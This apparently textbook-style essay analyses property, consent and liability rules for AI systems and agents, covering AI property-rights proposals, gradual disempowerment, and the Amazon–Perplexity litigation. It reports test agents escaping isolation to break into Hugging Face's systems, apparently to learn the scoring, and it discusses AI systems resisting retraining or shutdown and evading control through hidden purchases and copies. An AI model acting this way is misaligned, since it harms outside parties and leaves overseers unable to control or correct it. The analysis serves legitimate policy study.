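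The bidder pays $5,355 for shares worth $4,080 and diverts $20 from each of the 100 shares, or $2,000 in all. It makes a profit of $725, and the shareholders lose the same amount. If a quarter of the diverted money went to waste, the bidder would still make $225, so the takeover would go ahead even though it destroyed $500.

At Guidacres, owners bargaining separately could block a park that would have benefited everyone. Here, owners deciding separately let through a takeover that harms them all. In both cases, each owner ignores the effect of their decision on the others. (Takeovers can fail in the Guidacres way too. If the bidder would manage the company well and raise the shares to $120, nobody would want to sell at $105, and the improvement might never happen.)

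Forbidding people to sell their shares would stop the bad takeover but also most good ones. A better remedy is to let the shareholders vote on the bid as a group. Ruth would then choose between $92.75 for everyone and $100 for everyone, and would vote no. Another remedy is to make the bidder buy all the shares at the same price, as British takeover rules broadly require of anyone who acquires 30 per cent of the votes. This bidder would have to pay $10,500 for a company worth at most $10,000 to it, so it would not make the offer.

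Congress adopted something like the group vote for Alaska Natives. A 1971 law settled their land claims by giving them shares in new corporations that owned land and money, and barred them from selling the shares for 20 years. Congress later extended the bar for each corporation until its shareholders vote to lift it. A shareholder who needs cash still can't sell alone, so the poor owner's complaint remains. But the shareholders now decide as a group whether to keep the restraint, so it is closer than the Dawes trusts were to one that people choose for themselves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

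### Should AI systems own property?

The same problem could arise if AI systems became large buyers. An AI system can't legally own anything today. It belongs to a company, and in Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib, a law professor, says a bank probably couldn't open an account for one. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to make contracts, negotiate licences and perhaps go to court even though they are not legal persons. For now, an agent can choose what to buy, but a company owns what it buys.

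Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, in order to make humans safer. If an AI system can make long-term plans and its goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it, the company will want to retrain it or switch it off. Either would defeat the system's goals, so it has a reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have a reason to strike first.

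In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting, and would do better under any peaceful division that gave it more. But neither side could trust a treaty not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

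Small contracts don't have this weakness. Humans could sell an AI system computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment, and a court could enforce the bargain. Each trade would leave both sides better off, and a war would end all future trades. Property rights would let the AI system keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop others from taking it. Corporations, which are not human either, already have all these rights.

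Trade might continue even if AI systems were better than people at everything. Suppose an AI system can do research worth $1,000 an hour and needs an hour to repair a server. A technician takes five hours and charges $40 an hour. Doing the repair itself would take the system away from $1,000 of research, so it saves $800 by paying the technician $200.

Salib and Goldstein accept that this argument has limits. A weak AI system is no threat, and an extremely powerful one might defeat humanity with almost no losses and have no use for technicians. Trade could also end if AI systems were most short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy. Their proposal covers systems between these extremes, and they admit that such a system could use its earnings to become extremely powerful.

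Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* relies less on trade. Assadi thinks that AI systems with property would protect everyone's property, including that of people whose labour had become worthless, because each system could be the next to lose its own. He argues that the other 49 American states could win a war against Alaska and seize its wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, but don't because nobody would then feel that their property was safe, and the economy would suffer. He also thinks that if AI systems could demand wages, companies would have to build ones that wanted to repay the cost of training them, and so would have a commercial reason to make AI share human goals.

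Assadi recognises that the argument fails if a single AI system becomes strong enough to act alone, if AI systems can coordinate well enough not to need property law, or if they can settle on a rule that protects only AI systems' property. He doubts that they would settle on such a rule, since AI systems will probably differ from one another and work in organisations alongside people.

American history makes this last possibility harder to dismiss. When tribes lost 90 million acres of land, white families in Boston did not fear for their houses, because they could see whose property was at risk and most of the loss took place under statutes.

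Assadi does discuss earlier American policy, and argues that Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees was a damaging mistake because other tribes stopped trusting American promises. He thinks better of Thomas Jefferson's approach of encouraging tribes to farm more efficiently, so that they would need less land and could part with the rest. But a buyer can also use debt to obtain land without breaking any rule of property. Jefferson wrote privately in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt at government trading posts, because debtors became willing to give up land.

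### Losing control without a theft

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence over society without any sudden seizure of power. People influence the economy and the state partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because businesses need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI systems do most of the work, businesses and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

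Ordinary purchases could cause much of the harm. If a data centre earns $5,000 a year from an acre that a family can afford to rent for $1,000, the data centre will get the acre. The same goes for electricity. The resulting wealth can then be used to influence policy in ways that produce more wealth. On this account, AI systems would not need to take things without consent, which raises separate problems.

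*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual loss of human power. That is a strong assumption, because people might notice the change and respond. A government that saw families losing their homes to data centres, for example, could tax the data centres. But the response would have to come while voters still had enough influence to bring it about.

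People can have a complaint about sales that together shift control, even if every owner sold willingly at a good price. The usual argument for property rules is that such willing sales leave nobody with a complaint, and it works well when a sale affects only the buyer and the seller.

Suppose a town has 100 landowners, who elect the board that manages its water and electricity. Each plot is worth $100,000 to its owner, and an AI-run company offers $110,000 for each. Once the company has 51 plots, it will control the board and run the utilities for its own benefit, which will cost each of the 100 original owners $40,000. If an owner thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that her sale will be the decisive one, selling gains her $10,000 and costs her an average of $400 in lost control, so she sells.

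If 60 owners sell, they gain $600,000 in total, or $10,000 each, but the 100 families lose $4 million, or $40,000 each. Each seller is therefore $30,000 worse off, and each of the 40 owners who refused is $40,000 worse off. The sales also go ahead without the consent of the tenants or the children who will grow up there.

A company that buys up a town by agreement faces rising prices, but they would not help much here. This is because an owner's price includes her attachment to her house and only a tiny part of what everybody loses with the board.

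A human billionaire or an ordinary company could do the same, and some have bought up towns. An AI buyer might be more dangerous because it could negotiate with every owner at once, and because it would never die and leave its fortune to heirs who disagree. The new board might also run the utilities better, which would make the shift in control a benefit. We can't determine whether the shift is good or bad from the owners' consent to the sales.

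### What should stay off the market?

Calabresi and Melamed's example of the polluter suggests how to protect the town. The town could tax each sale about $78,000, which would spread the $4 million loss over the 51 sales needed for control. The company gains too little from most plots to pay that, so the town might as well forbid the sales and avoid having to collect the tax.

But the first 50 sales do harm only if the company goes on to buy a 51st plot. A cap of 30 plots would therefore protect the board while letting 30 owners collect their extra $10,000. When the danger is that one buyer will gain control, limiting how much one buyer may hold is usually better than stopping owners from selling.

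Other limits would block different ways of gaining power. Buyers could get around almost any of these limits by using subsidiaries or nominees, people who hold property in their own names while secretly following someone else's instructions.

| Limit | What it would block | How a hidden buyer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and public office are never for sale | Buying political power directly | Funding a human candidate who follows instructions |
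| Merger review | One very large acquisition | Using 50 subsidiaries to make purchases too small to review |
| Cap on ownership | Control of one town, company or industry | Dividing the holding among subsidiaries, each below the cap |
| Limit on land | Pushing out homes and farms | Paying residents to hold the title, or taking long leases |
| Limit on computing power | Rapid growth in an AI system's abilities | Renting from several suppliers under different names |
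| Ban on weapons | Winning control by force | Funding a security firm that owns the weapons |

The ban on selling votes has worked best, partly because of the secret ballot. A voter who takes $50 can't prove how she voted, so a buyer has little reason to pay. Owning property doesn't have to include a right to vote, and Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and many immigrants have secure property without full political rights. But banning vote sales doesn't stop a rich buyer from paying for campaigns or lobbying, so they suggest that AI systems should also have a duty not to invest in political influence.

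Merger review would be of limited help, because competition authorities mainly ask whether a deal would reduce competition and raise prices. A buyer that acquired farmland, a newspaper and a power station in the same county might pass every review, since the three don't compete with one another.

Limits on computing power and weapons deal more directly with the worry that an AI system could use honest earnings to become uncontrollable. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would require the systems to keep records of how they used computing power.

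An AI system that secretly buys computing power may not have harmed anyone yet, so ordinary damages would be zero. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how useful the purchase was to a system trying to escape control. If the purchase was worth $50 million to the system and regulators catch one such purchase in five, the penalty must exceed $250 million. Like the "kicker" for thieves, the penalty is meant to stop the act rather than set a price for it. They warn that overly harsh penalties could also make ordinary trade impossible.

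### Finding the real owner

All these limits depend on knowing who is buying. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes an automated newsletter that could go on finding articles, collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after every record of its owner had been lost. Someone could also build such a system to hide its owner, for example to avoid tax, and it could then undercut competitors who paid tax. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern had earlier suggested that software might run a company with no members, though a court might well refuse to recognise such a company.

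Copies of an AI system could also get around a cap on ownership. If the town's cap is 30 plots for each owner, a system and one copy of it could hold 60. The law could count owners together whenever they have an agreement, but that rule could miss copies, which might make the same decisions without communicating. It would be safer to count all copies as one owner. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely.

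The law can give nominees a reason to betray the buyer they hold land for. Suppose a company pays a resident $2,000 a year to hold a $110,000 plot on its behalf. If courts refuse to enforce the secret agreement, the resident can keep the plot, and the company can't sue. Fagan proposes bounties for people who capture ownerless AI systems, and a town could adapt the idea by paying residents who report these agreements. With a bounty of 10 per cent, the resident would gain the plot and $11,000 by reporting the company. Few buyers would trust 21 nominees on those terms, although a buyer that could threaten them might.

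A limit that applied only to AI systems would be easy to avoid even without nominees, because a company can own the land and let an AI system make the decisions. A cap on every owner would remove the need to prove who was making the decisions. But it would also restrict some human buyers who pose no danger, and block sales that sellers may badly need.

The town could reduce that cost by letting residents vote to raise the cap, as the Alaska corporations' shareholders can vote to allow sales. A family voting on the cap has to consider the whole town, which it could ignore when selling one plot. But the vote protects residents only while they can afford to say no. If the buyer already provides most of the town's jobs and tax revenue, the vote may protect them little better than the agreements to give up surplus land protected the tribes.

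## AI agents: ask first, or act and pay

A company that buys up a town has at least obtained each seller's consent. AI agents can also use websites, accounts and files whose owners never agreed to deal with them. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a mild case of this. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place an order. Amazon objects to the assistant even though the user wants it there.

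Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against entering computers without authorisation, and on a similar California law. It complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. It argued that Perplexity was trespassing even though it used "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity answered that Amazon's real objection was that AI agents do not see its advertisements.

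In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On her reading, Comet also needed Amazon's consent, and a customer could not waive that requirement.

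The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order within days and set it aside on 4 August. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals, as McCarthy explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but in September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

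Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge cut parts of it but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The courts have therefore not fully settled who needs Amazon's permission.

After the August ruling, Amazon still has its veto but has lost one way of enforcing it. Amazon could sue customers who break its terms, though few shops want to sue their customers over a $30 order. It can also block the agents, as it did in September with Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Muse's users began to see a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon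 also complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Identification matters for any rule of consent, because a shop can't refuse an agent that it mistakes for a human customer.

A liability rule would let the agents in for a fee. If the adverts a shopper would have seen earn Amazon $2 an order, and the agent saves the shopper time worth $5, a $2 fee would leave Amazon no worse off and the shopper $3 better off. With a veto, Amazon can refuse that fee, and it has a reason to because it has its own shopping agents. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that brands can opt out when Amazon's own agent shops on other companies' sites. That default is less strict than the one Amazon wants for Meta, which would have to get permission first.

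### A right to send an agent

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a limit on the platform's veto. Under a delegation right, an account holder could authorise an automated agent to do what she may already do by hand, but no more. She could withdraw the authority at any time. The right would not cover scraping a site or getting round its security.

One concern is that a store could block an agent after its developer has invested in it. Suppose it costs a developer $6 million to make its agent work well on one store, and the result is worth $10 million to the developer and its users. If the store can block the agent afterwards, it can demand half of the $10 million. That leaves $5 million to cover a cost of $6 million, so a developer who expects this won't build the agent. This is the holdup problem from patents, with a store in place of the patent owner.

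The developer could negotiate before it builds, as the doorbell's manufacturer could. Zhang and Xu assume that the parties can't write a contract covering the investments in advance, because agents, websites and security threats change too quickly. That seems true of the details, but a store could still promise access for three years at a fixed fee.

Giving users an unlimited right to send agents would create a different problem, because a developer won't spend $1 on a safeguard that prevents $3 of harm if the harm falls on the store or other customers. Zhang and Xu therefore suggest certification. A store could not turn away a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still refuse an agent that failed the standard. Certification would require, among other things, explicit authorisation from the user, auditable records, and limits on how often the agent visits.

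In Bell and Parchomovsky's terms this is a pliability rule, with the certificate as its trigger. It protects the agent's access without setting a price for it, so it doesn't work like a liability rule. If certified agents skip the adverts, Amazon apparently bears the loss. The certifier would also have to resist both developers who want a low standard and platforms that want an impossible one, or the trigger would be unreliable.

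Zhang and Xu's model favours users where their effort and the agent's ability create most of the value, and platforms where privacy or harm to outsiders matters more. A social network is a good example of the second. An agent that reads its user's inbox also reads what her friends wrote, and the friends have agreed to nothing. (Zhang and Xu tested the model with simulations, which they describe as illustrations rather than estimates of any real dispute.)

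### Whose permission?

According to Digital Trends, Meta says that Muse asks its user to confirm sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever Muse sends online. Neither the user's confirmation nor Sentinel's approval is permission from Amazon. Similarly, if the employees in *Jacque* told the truth, Steenberg's movers had their manager's permission but not the landowners'.

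Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform. He asks when, and how often, the agent should come back for the user's consent. She can consent to risking her own money, but she can't consent on behalf of a competitor whose listings the agent might tamper with, however often it asks her.

The rules AI companies publish for their systems are mostly about getting the user's permission. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, tells an agent to agree with its user on the limits of a long task, including its side effects, and to stay within them. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks it to stay within its authority, and suggests that the best time to pause for human confirmation is usually just before a destructive action. Neither document offers payment as a substitute for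 permission.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. That gives outsiders some protection, but a duty not to harm people is different from a duty to ask them first. Steenberg's movers did no measurable harm to the Jacques' field, but they crossed it without the Jacques' consent.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

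The agents got into computers that Hugging Face had not opened to them, and Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. OpenAI contained the agents, published a technical report and paused some of its training for two weeks. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. These steps may make another break-in less likely, but none of them compensates Hugging Face.

Requiring consent is much easier to justify here than in *Amazon*. Hugging Face was easy to find, nothing terrible would have happened while the agents waited for an answer, and nobody inside the company had invited them.

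Letting agents act and pay also has a practical difficulty, which is that the company responsible may not know it owes anything. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI concluded only on the 20th, about a week after the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, there might have been no bill. The problem of rich takers arises here too, since a company of OpenAI's size could pay an ordinary clean-up bill without much regret.

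### A folder worth deleting

A more ordinary action makes the two designs easier to compare. An agent is freeing up space on a storage account that its user shares with other firms, and finds an old folder belonging to one of those firms. Deleting it would save the user $10. Nine in ten owners wouldn't care, but one in ten still needs the folder and would lose $100. A court would award that owner only $40, because the rest of the loss is hard to prove. Asking the owner first costs $4 in delay and attention.

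If the agent deletes the folder and pays when it has to, its user gains $10 each time and owes $40 one time in ten, or $4 on average. That leaves $6. If the agent asks first, its user gets the $10 only nine times in ten, which is worth $9, and asking costs $4. That leaves $5. An agent working for its user will therefore delete the folder without asking.

Counting everyone's gains and losses, deleting without asking gains $10 each time but destroys $100 one time in ten, so the average net gain is zero. Asking is still worth $5 on average, because the one owner in ten who would lose $100 says no.

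| | Agent's side, if it acts | Agent's side, if it asks | Everyone, if it acts | Everyone, if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $6 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Damages of $100 | $0 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Gain of $50, owner unreachable | $46 | not possible | $40 | not possible |

With accurate damages, the agent asks first instead of acting. The damages don't have to be fully accurate, since any amount above $50 makes asking the better choice for the agent's side. But this assumes that every injured owner notices and claims. If only one in three does, damages of $100 have the same effect as damages of $33, and the agent stops asking.

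In the last row, the agent can't reach the owner, and leaving the folder alone gains nothing. Acting produces an average net gain of $40, counting everyone, including the owners who lose. If the agent could reach the owner, asking would produce $41, so even with the larger gain it should ask when it can.

### When the taker sets the price

The agent in that example knows the odds and the size of the loss, but a real agent would have to estimate them. An agent that acts whenever it expects to be able to compensate therefore sets the price itself instead of leaving it to an outsider, at least until somebody sues. It may have learned from training to complete tasks, and a low estimate of the harm lets it complete more of them.

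The agent also doesn't pay, since an AI system can't own money. The bill goes to its user or developer. A driver who has paid for one accident may slow down, but an agent may have no memory of the folder by the time the owner complains. The bill can still prevent future harm if it leads the developer to change the agent. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you, will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can easily explain.

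A mistaken estimate does more harm when many copies of an agent share it. Suppose the agent believes that only one owner in 100 would mind. Deleting then seems to be worth $9 to everyone and asking only $5.90, so deleting seems considerate. In fact, each deletion leaves people $5 worse off on average than asking would have. If a million copies make the same mistake, it costs $5 million. A million human assistants would make different mistakes, and many would have asked.

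Copies of an AI agent can do harm together even if each is right that its own action is harmless. One agent's visit to a small museum's website barely affects the museum. If 100,000 agents visit in the same minute for that reason, the site goes down, although no single visit caused the outage.

No one can pay for the largest harms. The law professor Gabriel Weil made this point in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). A company worth $10 billion might consider an action with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. If the action would earn it $50 million, it will go ahead.

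Weil's answer is to have courts award more for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose the same carelessness also has a one in ten chance of causing a minor accident that a court can deal with. To make up the missing $990 million, the court would have to award $9.9 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident. That would take almost everything the company has, and a judge would have to be confident about a catastrophe that never happened. Weil would also require insurance, which gives the insurer a reason to check the company's precautions. But insurers can't pay a trillion dollars either, and nobody can compensate people who have died.

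Smaller losses can be permanent too. If the agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs, paying for the storage doesn't bring them back, and payment can't undo strangers' reading of private messages. An agent can sometimes avoid such losses by moving the folder to an archive for 90 days and telling the owner. If archiving costs $1, the combined gain is $9, as long as owners who need the folder see the message and ask for it back. That is better than deleting or asking. It still takes a decision away from the owner, but for something as minor as an old folder, most owners would probably prefer it to another request for permission.

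### When asking doesn't work

An agent that takes 200 steps and waits two minutes for approval at each one spends nearly seven hours waiting. Its user will soon want to ignore the requests or approve them without reading them.

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. In February it had reported that new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had evidently moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

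An approval rate of 93 per cent doesn't by itself show that owners are careless. In the folder example, a perfectly careful owner would approve 90 per cent of requests. If owners overlooked half of the harmful requests, their approval rate would rise by only five percentage points, to 95 per cent, but the value of asking would fall from $5 to 50 cents, because one request in 20 would now end with an approved loss of $100. To learn whether owners are checking requests properly, a company would have to slip in some that they ought to refuse and count how many they catch.

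Anthropic's figures also come from users approving work on their own projects. Someone who may lose $100 has a reason to read the request, but a user has less reason to read it carefully when a stranger would bear the loss. A user's approval is therefore probably least reliable when it is meant to protect a third party.

Sometimes an agent can't get an answer in time, because the owner of the folder has closed its business or replies long after the decision matters. An agent that must wait indefinitely will miss some good opportunities, as in the last row of the table. But if silence counts as consent, an agent gains by asking at midnight with a ten-minute deadline. A fair rule would give the owner a minimum time to answer, and would let the agent act sooner only if waiting would do serious damage, much as the necessity privilege does for a ship in a storm.

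### If bargaining becomes cheap

AI agents might also make asking much easier. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind (and is not the Krier of Krier and Schwab), argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that agents could negotiate for people over harms now too small or scattered to bargain over. Shahidi and colleagues expect similar savings. If they are right, the main reason for liability rules becomes weaker.

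The folder example supports them. If the owner has an agent that can identify which folders the firm still needs, asking might cost 10 cents instead of $4. Asking would then be worth $8.90 to the user's side, compared with $6 for deleting and paying. Asking is better for the user's side whenever it costs less than $3, even though the court still awards only $40 for a loss of $100. Lowering the cost of asking can therefore partly make up for inaccurate damages.

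They would have helped less at Ravena. Atlantic Cement had seven neighbours to deal with, and the cost of talking to them was trivial next to a $45 million plant. The outcome was uncertain because of how much each neighbour might demand. Software could carry offers between the parties without their having to meet, which might have helped some of the angry litigants in Farnsworth's study. It would not have changed the minds of those who thought their right had no cash value.

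Amazon and Meta are better placed to bargain than almost anyone. They already do business with each other, they can afford all the lawyers they need, and Amazon said it was in direct talks with Meta over Muse. By late September the talks had led to a block and a pop-up instead of a deal. This shows that easy communication won't produce a deal when one side would rather keep customers away from a rival. It doesn't prove the block was wasteful, since Amazon may lose more from Muse than Meta's users gain.

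Easier access to information could also improve liability rules. An agent that can tell another agent what a folder is worth to its owner could also tell a court, if the court had reason to believe the agent. Krier and Schwab noticed that whatever makes bargaining hard often makes valuation hard too, and better information may likewise make both easier. If so, the stronger argument for consent is that the owner's agent answers to the owner, who can correct its mistakes or tell it to refuse for no reason.

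Access to these agents would matter a great deal, because a person without one might face 50 requests a day from other people's software and would soon approve them all. Refusing requests by default would protect her better than accepting them by default, though she would miss some bargains she might have liked.

### Boundaries

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that AI systems should respect a wider set of boundaries than property rights. In a series of essays that began in 2022, Andrew Critch argued that the usual theory of rational choice lacks a concept of the boundary between a living system and the world around it. A cell's membrane, a person's skin and a country's borders each control what passes through. Critch thought boundaries could give bargaining a natural starting point, in which nobody has yet intruded on anybody else.

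This comes closest to a property rule, because the holder can open the boundary to others, and outsiders can know to stay out without estimating what is inside. Smith made the same argument about the edge of a field. But a boundary around a person may be harder to see than a fence. If an agent writes 40 flattering messages to persuade a lonely man to buy something, it is unclear whether it has traded with him or crossed his boundary.

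David Dalrymple, another researcher, hoped to build on this idea mathematically. In his proposal, developers would describe the boundaries that matter in a formal model of the world, and an AI system could carry out a plan only with a proof that the plan was very unlikely to cause a serious violation. The proposal excludes a liability rule because no expected benefit, however large, would permit the system to cross a boundary.

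The developers' description might also leave no room for consent, depending on how they wrote it. A surgeon may cut through a patient's skin because the patient agreed. If the model represents only the cut, the result is an inalienability rule, which forbids the operation. For a property rule, the model must also represent consent, including whether the patient understood the question and was free to say no, which is much harder to specify than the location of the patient's skin.

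Almost everything a system does also crosses some boundary slightly. A delivery drone makes noise over people's gardens, and a data centre warms the river that cools it. A system that needed everyone's consent for such effects could do almost nothing, so the description must include thresholds, and someone has to decide how much noise is too much. Below the threshold people would have no claim, unless a liability rule or a tax made the system pay for small harms.

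A strict boundary would also have kept the Ploofs away from Putnam's dock. An emergency exception could be added, but one that is safe for a single sailor to use may not be safe for an agent that handles ten million tasks a day. Suppose ten of those tasks are real emergencies that justify using someone else's property without permission, and the agent mistakes one in every 1,000 of the rest for an emergency. It would wrongly take property about 10,000 times a day, roughly a thousand times for each justified taking. An agent that can reach a human within a minute should therefore ask even in what looks like an emergency, and take first only when a minute is too long to wait.
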